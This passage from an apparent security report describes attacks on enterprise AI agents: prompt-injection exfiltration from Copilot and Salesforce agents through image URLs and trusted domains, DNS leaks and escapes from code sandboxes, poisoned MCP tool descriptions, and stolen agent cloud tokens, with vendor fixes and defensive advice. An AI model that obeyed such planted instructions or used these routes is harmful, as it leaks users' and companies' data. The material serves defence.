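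Salesforce now shows who is behind each message and, by default, requires the user to confirm risky Slack actions. The name shown will presumably be that of the employee whose request set off the agent. That employee may know nothing about the planted lead, but colleagues will at least have someone to ask. The confirmation is the stronger fix because it comes before the message is sent, although it relies on the employee reading what the agent is about to post.

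Zenity reported the flaws on June 1, and the repairs took almost four months. Infosecurity Magazine dates the repair of the address filter to August 18, whereas Antipov and 三村 both say the repair was confirmed on August 19. Both dates could be right if Salesforce made the repair a day before Zenity verified it. Antipov and 三村 also say that the change that identifies the sender in Slack was made on August 20 and that all the repairs were complete on September 21, three days before Zenity published. Zenity says that the attacks it described no longer work.

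SalesBleed, like PipeLeak, has no CVE. 三村 found no confirmed real-world exploitation in public material. This is only partly reassuring, because customers might not have kept the records of image requests and domain lookups that would reveal an earlier theft.

### The same exits in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a ready-made assistant, unlike the agents that customers build in Copilot Studio. But it reads mail from strangers and can search an employee's files, and researchers have repeatedly extracted data from it by the routes already described.

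Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, published EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, in June 2025. An attacker sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot later retrieved the email to answer a question, the instructions made it put confidential data into the address of a Markdown image. Microsoft had restricted which servers Copilot's pages could load images from, but Zenity explains that the attack got around this by going through a trusted domain that Microsoft still owned. This worked because an allowlist controls which server the browser contacts, but not where that server forwards the request.

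Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called the underlying problem an "LLM Scope Violation", in which text from outside gets a model to use data that the text's author has no right to see. He later described ForcedLeak to The Hacker News as a variant of EchoLeak aimed at Salesforce. His team had an interest in being seen as first, but the comparison is fair, since both attacks sent the data out through a domain on a list of trusted domains.

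SearchLeak, which the data-security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026, did require an employee to click a prepared link. The attack combined three bugs in Copilot's enterprise search. The link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so the usual advice to check where a link goes would not have helped, and The Next Web notes that phishing filters were unlikely to flag it. The employee didn't have to type a prompt or enter a password. The attacker could then take emails, calendar entries and indexed files. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, also lists the one-time codes that many services email to confirm a login, which an attacker could perhaps use to get into other accounts.

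Microsoft assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2026-42824 and mitigated it. According to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw critical but scored it only 6.5 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5.

The team behind EchoLeak returned to Copilot after the network-security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three new attacks on December 3, 2026. The researchers used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts. All three attacks started with an email that the employee didn't need to open, and Microsoft's protection against indirect injection failed to stop them. An employee still had to use Copilot, because it had to process the email as part of a normal request, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click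 Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

One ReLeak attack resembled EchoLeak. Copilot put confidential data into an image's address, and Bing, Microsoft's search engine, sent the data to the attacker's server by fetching that address. In another attack, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing an address with data in it. Microsoft's systems then processed the file in the background and contacted the address. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, this could happen after the chat had ended, so a suspicious employee who closed the window would not have stopped it.

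Microsoft patched the flaw that let data out through files on November 11, 2026, and the one that let it out through pictures on November 15. Cato said it knew of no affected customers. It also complained that "too little progress has been made", which is to be expected from a company that sells protection for AI systems. The complaint is supported in one respect, because EchoLeak had already shown that a trusted Microsoft server could carry data past the restriction on pictures, and about seventeen months later Bing could do the same.

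### Exits from a code sandbox

The third ReLeak attack used Copilot's code interpreter. Many agents have such a tool because language models are unreliable at long calculations but can write short programs to do them. The platform runs the program in a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to contain whatever the code does. The sandbox's network restrictions matter a great deal, because code with an unrestricted connection can send a whole file straight to an attacker, without a picture or a link preview.

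According to Punto Informatico, Microsoft stated in its documentation that this sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. Cato's program still reached an outside server. Microsoft patched the flaw on September 17, 2026, and rated it 8.6 out of 10.

Researchers at Rubrik, a data-security company, had escaped Copilot's sandbox earlier that year through a flaw in the software that runs it. In the attack, which they called ChatMate, an employee uploaded an ordinary-looking document with hidden instructions. The sandbox had no internet connection, but its host machine did, and the flaw let code in the sandbox reach that machine. The attacker then had a two-way channel to the employee's Copilot and could ask it for documents containing passwords, while the employee saw only a harmless answer about the upload. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出* reports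 that Rubrik informed Microsoft in February 2026, and that Microsoft paid a $48,000 bounty and finished the repair on its own servers in April, leaving customers nothing to install.

On Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, customers have more control over this because they choose the Code Interpreter's network mode. Public mode gives the code access to the internet. Sandbox mode is meant to let it reach only S3, Amazon's file storage service. In VPC mode, the code runs inside a private network that the customer controls.

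Two security companies found that sandbox mode still answered domain-name lookups. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, showed that code in the sandbox could use these lookups to exchange data with outside machines. BeyondTrust's Phantom Labs published a similar finding on March 16, 2026. In its proof of concept, malicious instructions in a file could open a hidden control channel, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*. The researchers used that channel to run commands, list the customer's S3 storage and copy out complete files.

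The attacker needs a way to get code running in the sandbox, such as a file that someone gives the agent to analyse. The interpreter's execution role determines what data the code can take. Unit 42 found that AWS's starter toolkit created overly broad roles for agents. If the role could read only one folder, the same lookups would leak only that folder.

An AWS spokesperson told CSO, in an article reposted on longform.social, that the company's services were operating as expected and that sandbox mode resolves domain names so that code can use S3. BeyondTrust's researcher received a $100 gift card. AWS did change its documentation, which now describes the mode as having "limited external network access" and mentions these domain name lookups, according to VPNCentral's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration*.

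AWS is right that code must look up S3's name before connecting to it, but the code doesn't need to look up other names. A customer who chose a mode called "sandbox" for sensitive files could hardly have guessed from the name that code could query any name server. Both security companies sell products for this kind of problem, but they reached the same result, and AWS disputed only whether to call it a flaw. The OECD's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS* (2026) classifies the issue as a hazard because the risk was credible but no harm was reported.

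Particle News' *Researchers Show DNS Loophole Lets AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Leak Data* reports that AWS advised customers who need full isolation to use private-network mode together with a filter called Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall. Gębala, in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, tested the modes again on April 26, 2026, and found that private-network mode without the filter still let data out through DNS lookups, while sandbox mode had become much tighter. If his results are right, AWS had changed more than the documentation, and a customer who moved from sandbox mode to a private network without adding the filter could have been less protected than before.

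The filter blocks this route at the resolver. The customer lists the domains that the agent's code needs, and the resolver refuses to forward queries for any other name, so they never reach an attacker's name server. For an interpreter that only reads files from S3, the list can be very short. Someone has to keep it up to date, though, and remove domains whose owners let them expire.

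## How are an agent's tools and connections misused?

Blocking an agent's connections to outside servers doesn't stop an attacker who is chatting with the agent, because the attacker receives the data in the agent's answer. What the attacker can get depends on what the agent's tools can do and whose permissions those tools use.

### How a model picks a tool and fills in its inputs

Suppose a policyholder asks the insurer's agent about claim 4817. The model's prompt lists each tool's name, a plain-language description and the required inputs, such as a claim number. The model picks the tool that seems to fit and copies 4817 from the question as the tool's input.

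The model makes this choice by matching words, without checking whether the policyholder may see claim 4817. According to Microsoft's guidance on orchestration, Copilot Studio's planner selects tools largely by their names and descriptions, and "names matter more than anything". Microsoft warns in an FAQ that an agent may choose the wrong tool or prepare its inputs incorrectly. It also says that these inputs can include parts of the conversation or data from the event that started the agent, so they can come from a stranger's email.

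Makers can stop the model from filling in some of these inputs. When a maker adds a workflow to an agent as a tool, each input defaults to "Dynamically fill with AI", according to Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents*. The maker can instead enter a custom value, which the model can't change. A Microsoft training exercise uses custom values to fix the SharePoint site, library, file and table for a tool that works with a spreadsheet of job candidates. An injected instruction might still misuse rows in that table, but it couldn't point the tool at another file. Makers can also fill an input from a variable or a formula, according to an older Microsoft page, *Use plugin actions in Copilot Studio (preview)*. A variable is useful when the value has to differ between customers, since it could hold the logged-in customer's account number.

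A tool is too broad if it can do things the agent's job never requires. For example, a claims lookup that accepts any claim number is too broad for an agent that only answers claimants about their own claims. The Salesforce tool in Zenity's test on the customer-service replica had the same fault. The broadest tools can send a web request to any address. Microsoft (2026) lists risky uses of them among ten mistakes its security researchers see in customers' agents, because such requests often bypass the checks built into ready-made connectors.

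### Written limits and enforced limits

The insurer's maker could instruct the agent to discuss a claim only with the person who filed it. The model would probably follow this rule in most conversations, but an injection can override it, as in Zenity's test. The database would then return the claim because the rule exists only in the prompt.

The maker could instead build a tool that takes the customer's identity from the login and adds it to every query. Even if an attacker manipulated the model into requesting somebody else's claim, the query would find no matching record.

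Written instructions are still useful. Microsoft's list of ten mistakes includes agents with no instructions, since a model without a stated purpose is more likely to call tools in ways its maker didn't plan. But instructions mainly prevent accidents, and a company shouldn't rely on them to stop an attacker.

Microsoft's orchestration guidance similarly recommends handling payments, deletions and other irreversible actions with fixed steps that the model doesn't interpret. For medium-risk work, it suggests that the agent prepare the action and a manager approve it, or that the agent act alone only up to a certain value. It allows the model to plan freely for low-risk requests such as looking up information.

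Microsoft also recommends that agents ask users to confirm before making changes on their behalf. This protects an honest employee from instructions that someone else planted in a record, but it doesn't stop a dishonest user, who will confirm the change.

### Tenable's travel agent

In *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (December 11, 2025), the security company Tenable describes a test of what customers could do with a travel-booking agent. Its researchers built the agent in Copilot Studio and filled a SharePoint file with invented names and card numbers, so they exposed no real customer's data.

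The agent had three ready-made SharePoint operations. It used "create item" to book a trip, "get item" to send a customer a reservation summary, and "update item" to change details such as travel dates or the number of guests. It also had a knowledge base with the prices of extras such as spa days. The researchers gave the agent restrictive instructions, then played a customer who had access only to the chat. No employee took part.

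The agent's instructions kept it from revealing its tools when asked directly. But when the request was rephrased as a known type of prompt injection, the agent listed all its actions with descriptions.

The agent revealed three customers' card details in response to an ordinary request for reservations 23 to 25, with no injection needed. The researchers had chosen the "get item" operation over "get items" because they expected it to limit customers to one reservation at a time. "Get item" returns one record per call, but the agent called it several times and put all the details in one reply.

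The tool accepted any reservation number without checking who had made the booking. This was a more serious fault than the repeated calls that Tenable emphasises, because even one call could expose a stranger's card. The reservation numbers were also consecutive, which made others easy to guess. To prevent this, the agent needed an operation that took the customer's identity from a login, returned only that customer's reservations, and left out the card number, which a trip summary doesn't need.

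The agent needed the "update item" operation to change dates and guest numbers, but the operation could also write to the price field. An injected message made the agent change a trip's price from $1,000 to $0. The test changed only a number in the researchers' own file, though Tenable describes it as booking a free trip. A real travel company would lose money only if nobody checked the price against the price list before the customer travelled.

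A narrower operation would accept only new dates and a new number of guests. Ordinary software would then calculate the price, so the model could not set it. A rule that rejected a price of zero would be a poor substitute, because the customer could ask for $1.

Tenable's advice is for customers, and its article mentions no patch from Microsoft. Tenable recommends mapping every tool an agent can use, splitting up files that contain sensitive data, and limiting changes to particular fields. The article also promotes a Tenable product for securing AI systems, but these fixes don't require it. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* attributes the weakness to how the agent interprets language and to its broad permissions, not to the platform's code. Permissions seem more important, since a model that interpreted the request for reservations 23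 to 25 perfectly would still have had a tool that could return them.

The maker made both mistakes, but the platform made them easy. Its broad SharePoint operations come ready to use, while someone has to design and build narrower ones. Microsoft's advice to keep payments away from the model would probably have prevented the free trip if the maker had read it and recognised that a price field counts as part of a payment.

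### Whose credentials does a connector use?

Tenable's imaginary customers wouldn't have had accounts on the travel company's SharePoint site, so the agent needed somebody else's. For an agent that serves employees, the maker usually has a choice:

- **The user's credentials.** Each employee signs in to the connected system, which applies that employee's own permissions. If an employee can't open a record, the agent can't open it for them.
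- **The maker's credentials.** The platform stores the maker's connection and uses it for everyone, so the connected system treats every request as if the maker had made it.
- **A shared account.** The organisation creates an account for the agent. All its users get the same access, but administrators can limit that access to the agent's job. The access also doesn't grow when the maker gets a promotion.

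Makers often have an innocent reason for letting an agent use their own credentials. On a Microsoft support forum, Duffy (2026) explained that he wanted colleagues to get answers from ServiceNow through his agent, and that his own read-only access was enough. He reported that the setting for maker-provided credentials worked. An older version of Microsoft's *Configuring end user authentication* recommended this approach for low-risk uses, such as finding the support team's phone number for a postal area. The risk depends on what else the maker's account can access.

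A claims manager at the insurer might build an agent to save her department from searching through files. She links it to the claims system with her own account, which can open ordinary claims, fraud investigations and complaints about her staff. She intends the agent to search only ordinary claims. She tests it, gets good answers, and shares it with all 40 people in the department.

A clerk then asks the agent whether a customer he knows is under investigation. The model finds a suitable tool and fills in the customer's name. The connector sends the query with the manager's credentials. The claims system confirms that the manager may read fraud files and returns the file. If the clerk had searched the claims system himself, it would have denied him access.

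The clerk needed only access to the agent and an ordinary question. The claims system's access control failed because it checked the manager's permissions instead of the clerk's. The system's log may also record the manager as the person who opened the file, which would complicate any later inquiry. If the connector had used the clerk's credentials, the system would have refused the query. A shared account that could read only ordinary claims would also have protected the fraud file, without requiring the clerks to sign in.

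Maker credentials also give an outsider more to steal. If someone plants instructions in a claim form and the clerk asks the agent to summarise it, the injected text can make a tool access anything the manager can open. User credentials would reduce the damage but not prevent it, because the agent could still reach everything the clerk can open. SalesBleed exposed sales records even though it was limited to what the user could open.

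Microsoft's list of mistakes includes an even worse case, in which a support employee connects a help-desk agent to an internal database and doesn't require a login, assuming only colleagues will use it. Microsoft says it often finds agents like this, but gives no number. If such an agent also uses its maker's credentials, anyone with the link can use the maker's access without an account.

### Microsoft's defaults and what administrators can change

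Microsoft's statements about default credentials are somewhat confusing. In its February 2026 list, Microsoft says that Copilot Studio's tools use the end user's credentials by default, and that an automatic scan warns makers who switch to their own. But it says in the same post that makers sometimes use their own credentials because that is "the default setting of certain tools". In its documentation on maker credentials, it says that environments allow both kinds by default. These statements can all be true if most tools start with the user's credentials, some start with the maker's, and makers can switch. An administrator would need to check each tool to know which credentials it uses.

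Administrators can block maker-provided credentials with a setting in the Power Platform admin center. The setting applies to an environment, which is a separate workspace for a company's agents, or to a group of environments. It covers connectors, built-in actions and automated workflows, and also prevents makers from storing credentials such as API keys. Once it is on, all existing agents in the environment immediately switch to the user's credentials, and their users have to sign in to the connected services.

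The setting is off by default and was due to reach all customers on August 25, 2026, according to a Microsoft notice reposted by itelio. An earlier notice on itelio's site gave a date of October 30, 2025, for what appears to be the same control. Microsoft (2026) still listed it as in development on its product roadmap on July 2, 2026. In the meantime, many companies may have built up agents that run on their makers' accounts.

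Microsoft warns that turning the setting on will break scheduled and event-triggered agents, because nobody is present to sign in. The insurer's email agent, for example, would stop answering customers. A company could instead put the agents that employees chat with in one environment, with maker credentials blocked, and unattended agents in another. It could build the unattended agents from a separate account that has access only to what those agents need. This takes more planning than changing one setting, and the second environment would need close supervision because its agents use stored credentials and read email from strangers.

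Microsoft warns that a published agent can still receive requests after people stop using it, and that its maker's connection may still work. Other agents keep running after their owners have left the company. Administrators can look for both kinds in the Power Platform inventory and quarantine the ones they want to retire.

### Tools that outsiders supply

In the cases so far, the organisation chose its tools' permissions itself, even if it chose badly. When it uses tools from outside suppliers, it also relies on text that someone else writes and can change.

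The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the standard for connecting tools to models. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) divides the system around MCP into hosts, servers and registries. A host is the application that uses the tools, such as an agent-building platform or a desktop assistant. A server is a program that offers tools, and a registry is a catalogue where people find servers.

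When an agent connects, the server sends a list of its tools, and the platform adds that list to the model's prompt. The server runs the tools when the model calls them. Companies can therefore connect one server to many agents without writing new software each time, which is a large part of the standard's appeal.

In tool poisoning, the description that helps a model choose a tool also contains instructions to do something else. AI Central's *The Model Context Problem* credits the discovery to Invariant Labs and gives the example of a calculator whose description tells the model to read a private key from the user's computer and include it with the calculation. This sends the key to the tool's supplier, while the user sees only a calculator.

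The insurer would have the same problem if it added a currency converter from a dishonest supplier. The converter needs only an amount and a currency, but its description could steer the model into sending a customer's claim record as well. The record would leave in an ordinary tool call to a supplier the insurer had approved, so the attack wouldn't need a picture or a link. A poisoned description can also affect calls to the agent's other tools, because the model processes all the descriptions together. The supplier can do this without an account at the insurer, as long as a maker adds the tool.

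AI Central also reports results from MCPTox, an August 2025 benchmark with 1,312 malicious test cases based on 45 real servers. Of the 20 agents tested, the most vulnerable used OpenAI's o1-mini and followed the malicious instructions 72.8% of the time. Much newer models have since replaced o1-mini, so the result shows that the attack is practical but not how often it would work today.

Suppliers can change a description after a maker has approved it. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* (2025) presented this as a benefit, because MCP connectors keep names, inputs and descriptions "in sync" with the server and save makers from updating them by hand. Pluto Security found that Copilot Studio fetches the descriptions again for each new chat session. If a supplier changes one, the next conversation uses the new text, and the maker isn't notified or asked to approve it again.

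In Pluto Security's tests, the platform reliably recognised openly worded instructions in tool descriptions, ignored them and showed the user a security notice. Less obvious text got through and put a clickable link in the agent's answer, with nothing to show that the link came from a tool supplier. Pluto Security has withheld the details while Microsoft reviews its findings. Until any fix arrives, a company can limit agents to servers it has reviewed, keep a copy of each approved description, and regularly compare it with what the server currently sends.

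Microsoft makes customers responsible for outside MCP servers but gives administrators some control over them. Copilot Studio treats each server as a connector, so data policies can restrict which ones makers may add. Pluto Security found that each user must enable the connection before an agent can call the tool. This prevents a new server from running unnoticed, but it doesn't tell users if the tool's description later changes. Microsoft also advises companies to look for MCP tools that use their maker's credentials, since anyone who can misuse such a tool acts with the maker's permissions.

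The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is unlikely to enforce security itself. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the protocol's largest revision, released on July 28, 2026, shifts security enforcement from the protocol to companies' endpoints and developers.

### Ox Security's study

Ox Security, which sells software-security products, analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026 to find out how common malicious tools are, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The components came from two large package collections, npm (JavaScript) and PyPI (Python), and from MCP servers and agent skills.

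Prompt injection or tool poisoning appeared in 22% of the MCP servers that Ox had flagged as suspicious. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report how many servers Ox flagged, so a company can't use this figure to estimate how likely a randomly chosen MCP server is to be poisoned.

The percentages are more useful for comparing methods of attack. Of the flagged MCP servers, 16% contained code that runs when someone installs or loads the component, a common trick in malicious software packages. A larger share contained prompt injection or tool poisoning. Of the flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and none contained such code. Ox also reports that 44% of skills, presumably of the flagged ones, had instructions to send data out. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss many of these components, because the harmful part is ordinary prose.

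Ox could identify who owned the source of only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. It also found that 67% of the servers ran on infrastructure their publishers controlled. A customer can read the descriptions that such a server sends, but can't check which code it runs or whether the publisher has changed it. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that an earlier Ox analysis found security shortcomings among more than 15,000 MCP servers.

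Ox's 82% figure must mean that 82% of the malicious servers were already malicious in the first version it observed, though Infosecurity Magazine doesn't make this explicit. Comparing these servers' descriptions with earlier copies would not have exposed them, because Ox had no clean copies to compare. Some may have started out harmless and changed before Ox first looked at them. Still, the figure suggests that a company should put most of its effort into reviewing a tool before any agent uses it, and use later comparisons to catch the remaining cases.

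## How does an agent's cloud identity open the rest of an account?

An attacker who misuses an agent's tools can do only what those tools allow. On a developer platform, though, the agent is also a program running on a rented machine, and that machine can obtain credentials for the agent's cloud identity. An attacker who copies those credentials can send requests from their own computer, without the tools or the model, and do anything the identity is allowed to do until the credentials expire.

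### How code in the cloud gets credentials

Suppose the insurer rebuilds its support agent on a developer platform, with a Python tool that reads claim documents from cloud storage. The storage service returns a document only to an identity with permission to read it, so the tool needs credentials. The developers could write a permanent key into the code, but anyone who saw the code could use the key.

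Cloud providers avoid this with a metadata service, an internal web address that only programs on the same machine can reach. The tool gets its document in four steps:

1. The insurer deploys the agent with an identity attached. On Google Cloud this can be a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages so that a service can reach a customer's resources. On Amazon's cloud it is an execution role, the set of permissions under which an agent or its code runs.
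2. The platform creates temporary credentials for that identity and makes them available at the metadata address.
3. The tool's code requests the credentials. A standard software library usually does this automatically, so the developers may never notice it.
4. The code sends the credentials to the storage service along with its request. The storage service checks the identity's permissions and returns the document.

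Temporary credentials are safer than a permanent key because they soon expire, but the metadata service gives them to any program on the machine that asks. BeyondTrust, which also tested AgentCore's sandbox, reported in its 2026 analysis *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* that any code running in an agent's small virtual machine on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore can read the role's credentials. That code could be a tampered software package, a program the model wrote for a calculation, or an intruder's command.

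Providers make the request slightly harder by requiring a special header, and AWS also requires a short preliminary exchange. This helps when an attacker can only make a simple tool fetch a web page, because the tool can't add the header, but an attacker who has code on the machine can do everything the standard library does. AWS wipes the machine after each session, but credentials already copied off it keep working until they expire.

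### Permissions and scopes

On Google Cloud, two separate limits determine what someone can do with a stolen token, a string of characters used as a temporary credential.

The first limit on what an agent's cloud identity can do is its permissions, which specify operations on resources, such as reading the files in a particular storage bucket. Administrators assign permissions in bundles called roles through the cloud's identity and access management (IAM) system.

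The second limit is the token's OAuth scopes. OAuth is a common standard for giving programs limited access to an account, and each scope specifies a service or a type of use, such as reading from storage or using Gmail. Two tokens for the same identity can have different scopes.

A request succeeds only if the identity's permissions and the token's scopes both allow it. If the insurer's agent identity is allowed to read and change claim files but the token has a read-only storage scope, the token can't be used to change a file. If the token has a Gmail scope but the identity has no permission for anybody's mailbox, the token can't be used to read any mail. A long list of scopes may therefore look more dangerous than it is.

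### What Google's default service agent could read

Unit 42 tested how far such a token could reach from an agent on Google's Vertex AI and published the results in *Double Agents* on March 31, 2026. The researchers wrote an agent with Google's Agent Development Kit, a code library, and gave it a tool that requested credentials from the metadata service and returned them in its answer. Once they had deployed the agent on Vertex AI Agent Engine, any call to it gave them a working token.

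The researchers hadn't chosen an identity for the agent, so the platform attached its default service agent. Google had given this account permission to list all the storage buckets in the customer's project and read every file in them. (A project is the unit in which Google's customers group their resources.) The storage permissions that Unit 42 lists allow reading but not changing or deleting.

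Most of those files may be unrelated to the agent's work. If the insurer kept scanned medical reports in the same project as an agent that answered questions about office parking, the agent's token could give access to the reports.

The token also gave access to Google's own material. While deploying their agent, the researchers had noticed the name of a restricted Google repository in the logs. It held container images, which are packaged copies of a program with all the files it needs to run. The researchers couldn't open the repository with an ordinary customer account, but they could with the service agent's token. They downloaded the images at the core of Agent Engine and found the names of many others. They also found deployment files in the Google-managed project that hosted their agent. One of these files named internal Google projects and buckets, but Google's access controls blocked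 the researchers when they tried to open a restricted bucket listed there.

Given that refusal, SecurityWeek's *Google Addresses Vertex Security Issues After Researchers Weaponize AI Agents* described the access too broadly when it reported that an attacker could get "unrestricted access" to the Google project that hosts Vertex AI. Unit 42 had shown only that the token could read certain images and deployment files that Google had meant to restrict.

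The consequences would have been far worse if the token could have changed those images, because Google uses them to run other customers' agents. Google's security team confirmed to Unit 42 that the service agent can't alter production images and that nobody can override the controls that prevent it. So the study exposed some of Google's code but found no way into other customers' agents. Unit 42 also warned that the platform stored agents' code in a Python file format that can run commands when software loads it. Anyone able to alter such a file might take over the agent, but the researchers didn't test whether an attacker could alter one.

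The token's scopes, which customers couldn't remove, covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive in Google Workspace. However, the service agent had no permissions for Workspace data by default, so an attacker couldn't use the token to open anyone's mail or documents. Unit 42 describes the missing permissions as an effective boundary and the scopes as a latent risk.

This description seems fair, since only one of the two limits had any effect and a customer could weaken it by accident. Google tells customers who want to use a spreadsheet as a source for BigQuery, its data warehouse, to share the sheet with a different service agent's email address. If an employee at the insurer shared a sheet with the agent's own identity in the same way, code that took the token could presumably read the sheet.

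The study's main limitation is that the researchers deployed the malicious agent themselves. They didn't show that a customer's question, an email or a document could make a legitimate agent reveal its token. Unit 42 suggests that criminals could publish ready-made agents that look useful and wait for developers to deploy them. It gives no example of this, though Ox Security's findings about malicious skills and packages in public collections make it plausible. Unit 42's owner, Palo Alto Networks, sells products for finding agents with excessive permissions, so the study is also advertising for the company.

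### From a limited account to the service agent

A developer who can deploy an agent may already have access to the project's storage, in which case the stolen token adds little. Shparaga and Hasson (2026) had tested this question two and a half months earlier in *Double Agent*, starting with accounts that had very few permissions. They described two ways to reach a more powerful service agent. Both researchers work at XM Cyber, which sells software that finds such paths in customers' systems.

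One attack required an account with permission to update an existing agent. The researchers put malicious code inside an ordinary currency-conversion tool and updated the agent with it. When anyone used the tool, whether the attacker or an unsuspecting colleague, the code ran and gave the researchers control of the agent's machine. From there they obtained the default service agent's token.

The researchers needed no storage permissions of their own to update the agent, but the token let them read the storage buckets and gave them access to the project's chat sessions and the agents' memories. The permissions they list also allow changes to memories. This answers part of the question that Unit 42's study leaves open. A contractor who is only allowed to maintain agents could read files the company never meant them to see.

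The other way used Ray on Vertex AI rather than an AI agent. Ray on Vertex AI lets customers spread machine-learning work across a cluster of machines, and Google attaches a different service agent to the cluster's main machine. The researchers found that someone with the read-only Vertex AI Viewer role could open a session on that machine with full administrator rights, take the service agent's token, and use it to read and write storage files and BigQuery data.

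Scopes did limit the damage here. This second service agent had permission to obtain tokens for other accounts, which might have given access to much more of the project. But the stolen token's scopes didn't cover such IAM operations, so the attempt failed. In Unit 42's study, the scopes were wide, and narrow permissions protected the customer instead.

Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended" and forwarded the report to its product team. Google's position follows from the platform's design. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* explains that a resource acts under its own identity, and that the data it can reach depends on that identity's permissions, not those of the person who created it. This lets a long training job keep reading data when nobody is logged in.

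The design is safe only if administrators understand that anyone who controls a resource also controls its identity. They might work that out for the permission to update agents, since an update replaces code. Expecting them to work it out for a role named "Viewer" is much harder to defend, because they give people that role on the understanding that it is supposed to be harmless.

Shparaga and Hasson advise customers to restrict who may update agents, to check everyone who has the Viewer role in projects with Ray clusters, and to turn on the platform's threat detection for agents. The first two are stronger because they don't depend on noticing the theft in time.

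### Google's defaults since the studies

After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. It also recommended that customers replace the default service agent with their own account (The Hacker News, 2026). Unit 42 says that Google has also changed how the Agent Development Kit deploys agents and that the team's test code may no longer work. It doesn't describe the change as a fix for the permissions.

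Google has brought its Vertex AI services together under Gemini Enterprise, according to ITPro's *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment*. Google's documentation now calls Agent Engine "Agent Runtime", so customers may have to look for the current settings under that name.

In April 2026, Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* recommended giving each agent its own identity but labelled the option a preview. By June, Google Cloud had removed the label and kept the recommendation. However, a developer who didn't choose an identity still got the shared service agent, and that had not changed in the August version of the page.

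The shared account's current access is less clear. In July, Google's general page on access control stated that service agents' permissions "can include" read-only access to all Cloud Storage and BigQuery data in a project. This describes service agents in general, so it doesn't establish whether the shared account still has every permission Unit 42 found. Customers can check by looking up the role Google has granted the account in their own project.

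The recommended option, giving each agent its own identity, would have changed Unit 42's result considerably. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, such an agent starts with access only to basic functions, such as logging and calling models, and to its own sessions, memories and sandboxes. The insurer would have to grant access to the claims bucket separately, and the parking agent would never get it.

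Google also ties the agent's token to a certificate on the machine where the agent runs. If someone copies the token and uses it elsewhere, Google's services reject it. This prevents the last step of both token thefts from Agent Engine, in which the researchers used the token outside the agent. It probably doesn't stop malicious code that makes its requests from the agent's machine, so the narrow permissions still matter.

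Developers have to choose this identity when they create the agent. They can also turn off the certificate check, for instance if several agents need to share tokens, but Google strongly discourages it.

The older alternative is a service account that the customer chooses. Its permissions can be limited to what the agent's job requires, and whoever deploys the agent needs explicit permission to use that account. But an account shared by several agents needs the permissions that each of them requires. If the insurer's parking agent and claims agent used the same account, the parking agent would again be able to read claims.

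### Roles from AgentCore's starter toolkit

On Google's platform, the overly broad identity came from an account that Google manages. Unit 42 found a similar problem on AgentCore, in roles that AWS's software created inside the customer's own account. It reported the problem to AWS on November 17, 2025, and published the finding in 2026.

AWS offered a starter toolkit, a command-line program that simplifies setting up an agent. It created the runtime, a memory store, a repository for the agent's container image, and an execution role. Each agent needed access only to its own memory and image. But the toolkit wrote these permissions with a wildcard, which matches every resource of that kind, so they applied across the whole account.

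Unit 42 found that an agent with this role could:

- read and change any AgentCore agent's memory
- download any container image in the account, including images of programs that had nothing to do with AI
- run code in any code interpreter
- start any other agent.

These permissions are more dangerous together than separately. Suppose the insurer used the toolkit for two agents, one that drafts marketing text and one that helps fraud investigators. An attacker who controls the marketing agent wants to read the investigators' conversations. The role allows this, but the request must include the identifier of the fraud agent's memory store, which is hard to guess.

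The attacker can find the identifier by using the permission to download images, because the fraud agent's image includes a configuration file that contains it. With the identifier, the attacker can read the conversation history or add false entries to it. Identifiers make poor secrets because the software that uses them has to store them somewhere.

The interpreter permission can extend the attack beyond AgentCore. An interpreter has its own execution role, separate from the calling agent's role. If the insurer had let the fraud agent's interpreter read bank records, the marketing agent could read them too by running code in that interpreter, even though its own role gave it no access to them.

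In *AgentCore or AgentSore*, Torkura (2026) reproduced the attack for Mitigant, which sells simulated attacks on customers' clouds. He set up a malicious agent with the toolkit's role and a victim agent in the same account. The run took about four minutes, most of it spent creating the agents. A single request returned the victim's conversation history, which included passwords for other software, revenue figures and identity checks. Mitigant had created both agents, so the history only illustrates what an agent's memory could contain.

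Torkura also points out that an attacker can take over a stronger interpreter role only if the account contains one. The memory attack doesn't need such a role and works whenever another agent has a memory store and an image that reveals its identifier.

Unit 42 called its finding "Agent God Mode", which is somewhat exaggerated. The permissions it describes cover AgentCore and the container images but don't directly include the account's databases or file storage. Access to every image is still serious, because images often contain a company's source code and sometimes its passwords.

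AWS didn't dispute the finding. It told Unit 42 that the toolkit's roles didn't follow the principle of least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". It added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing.
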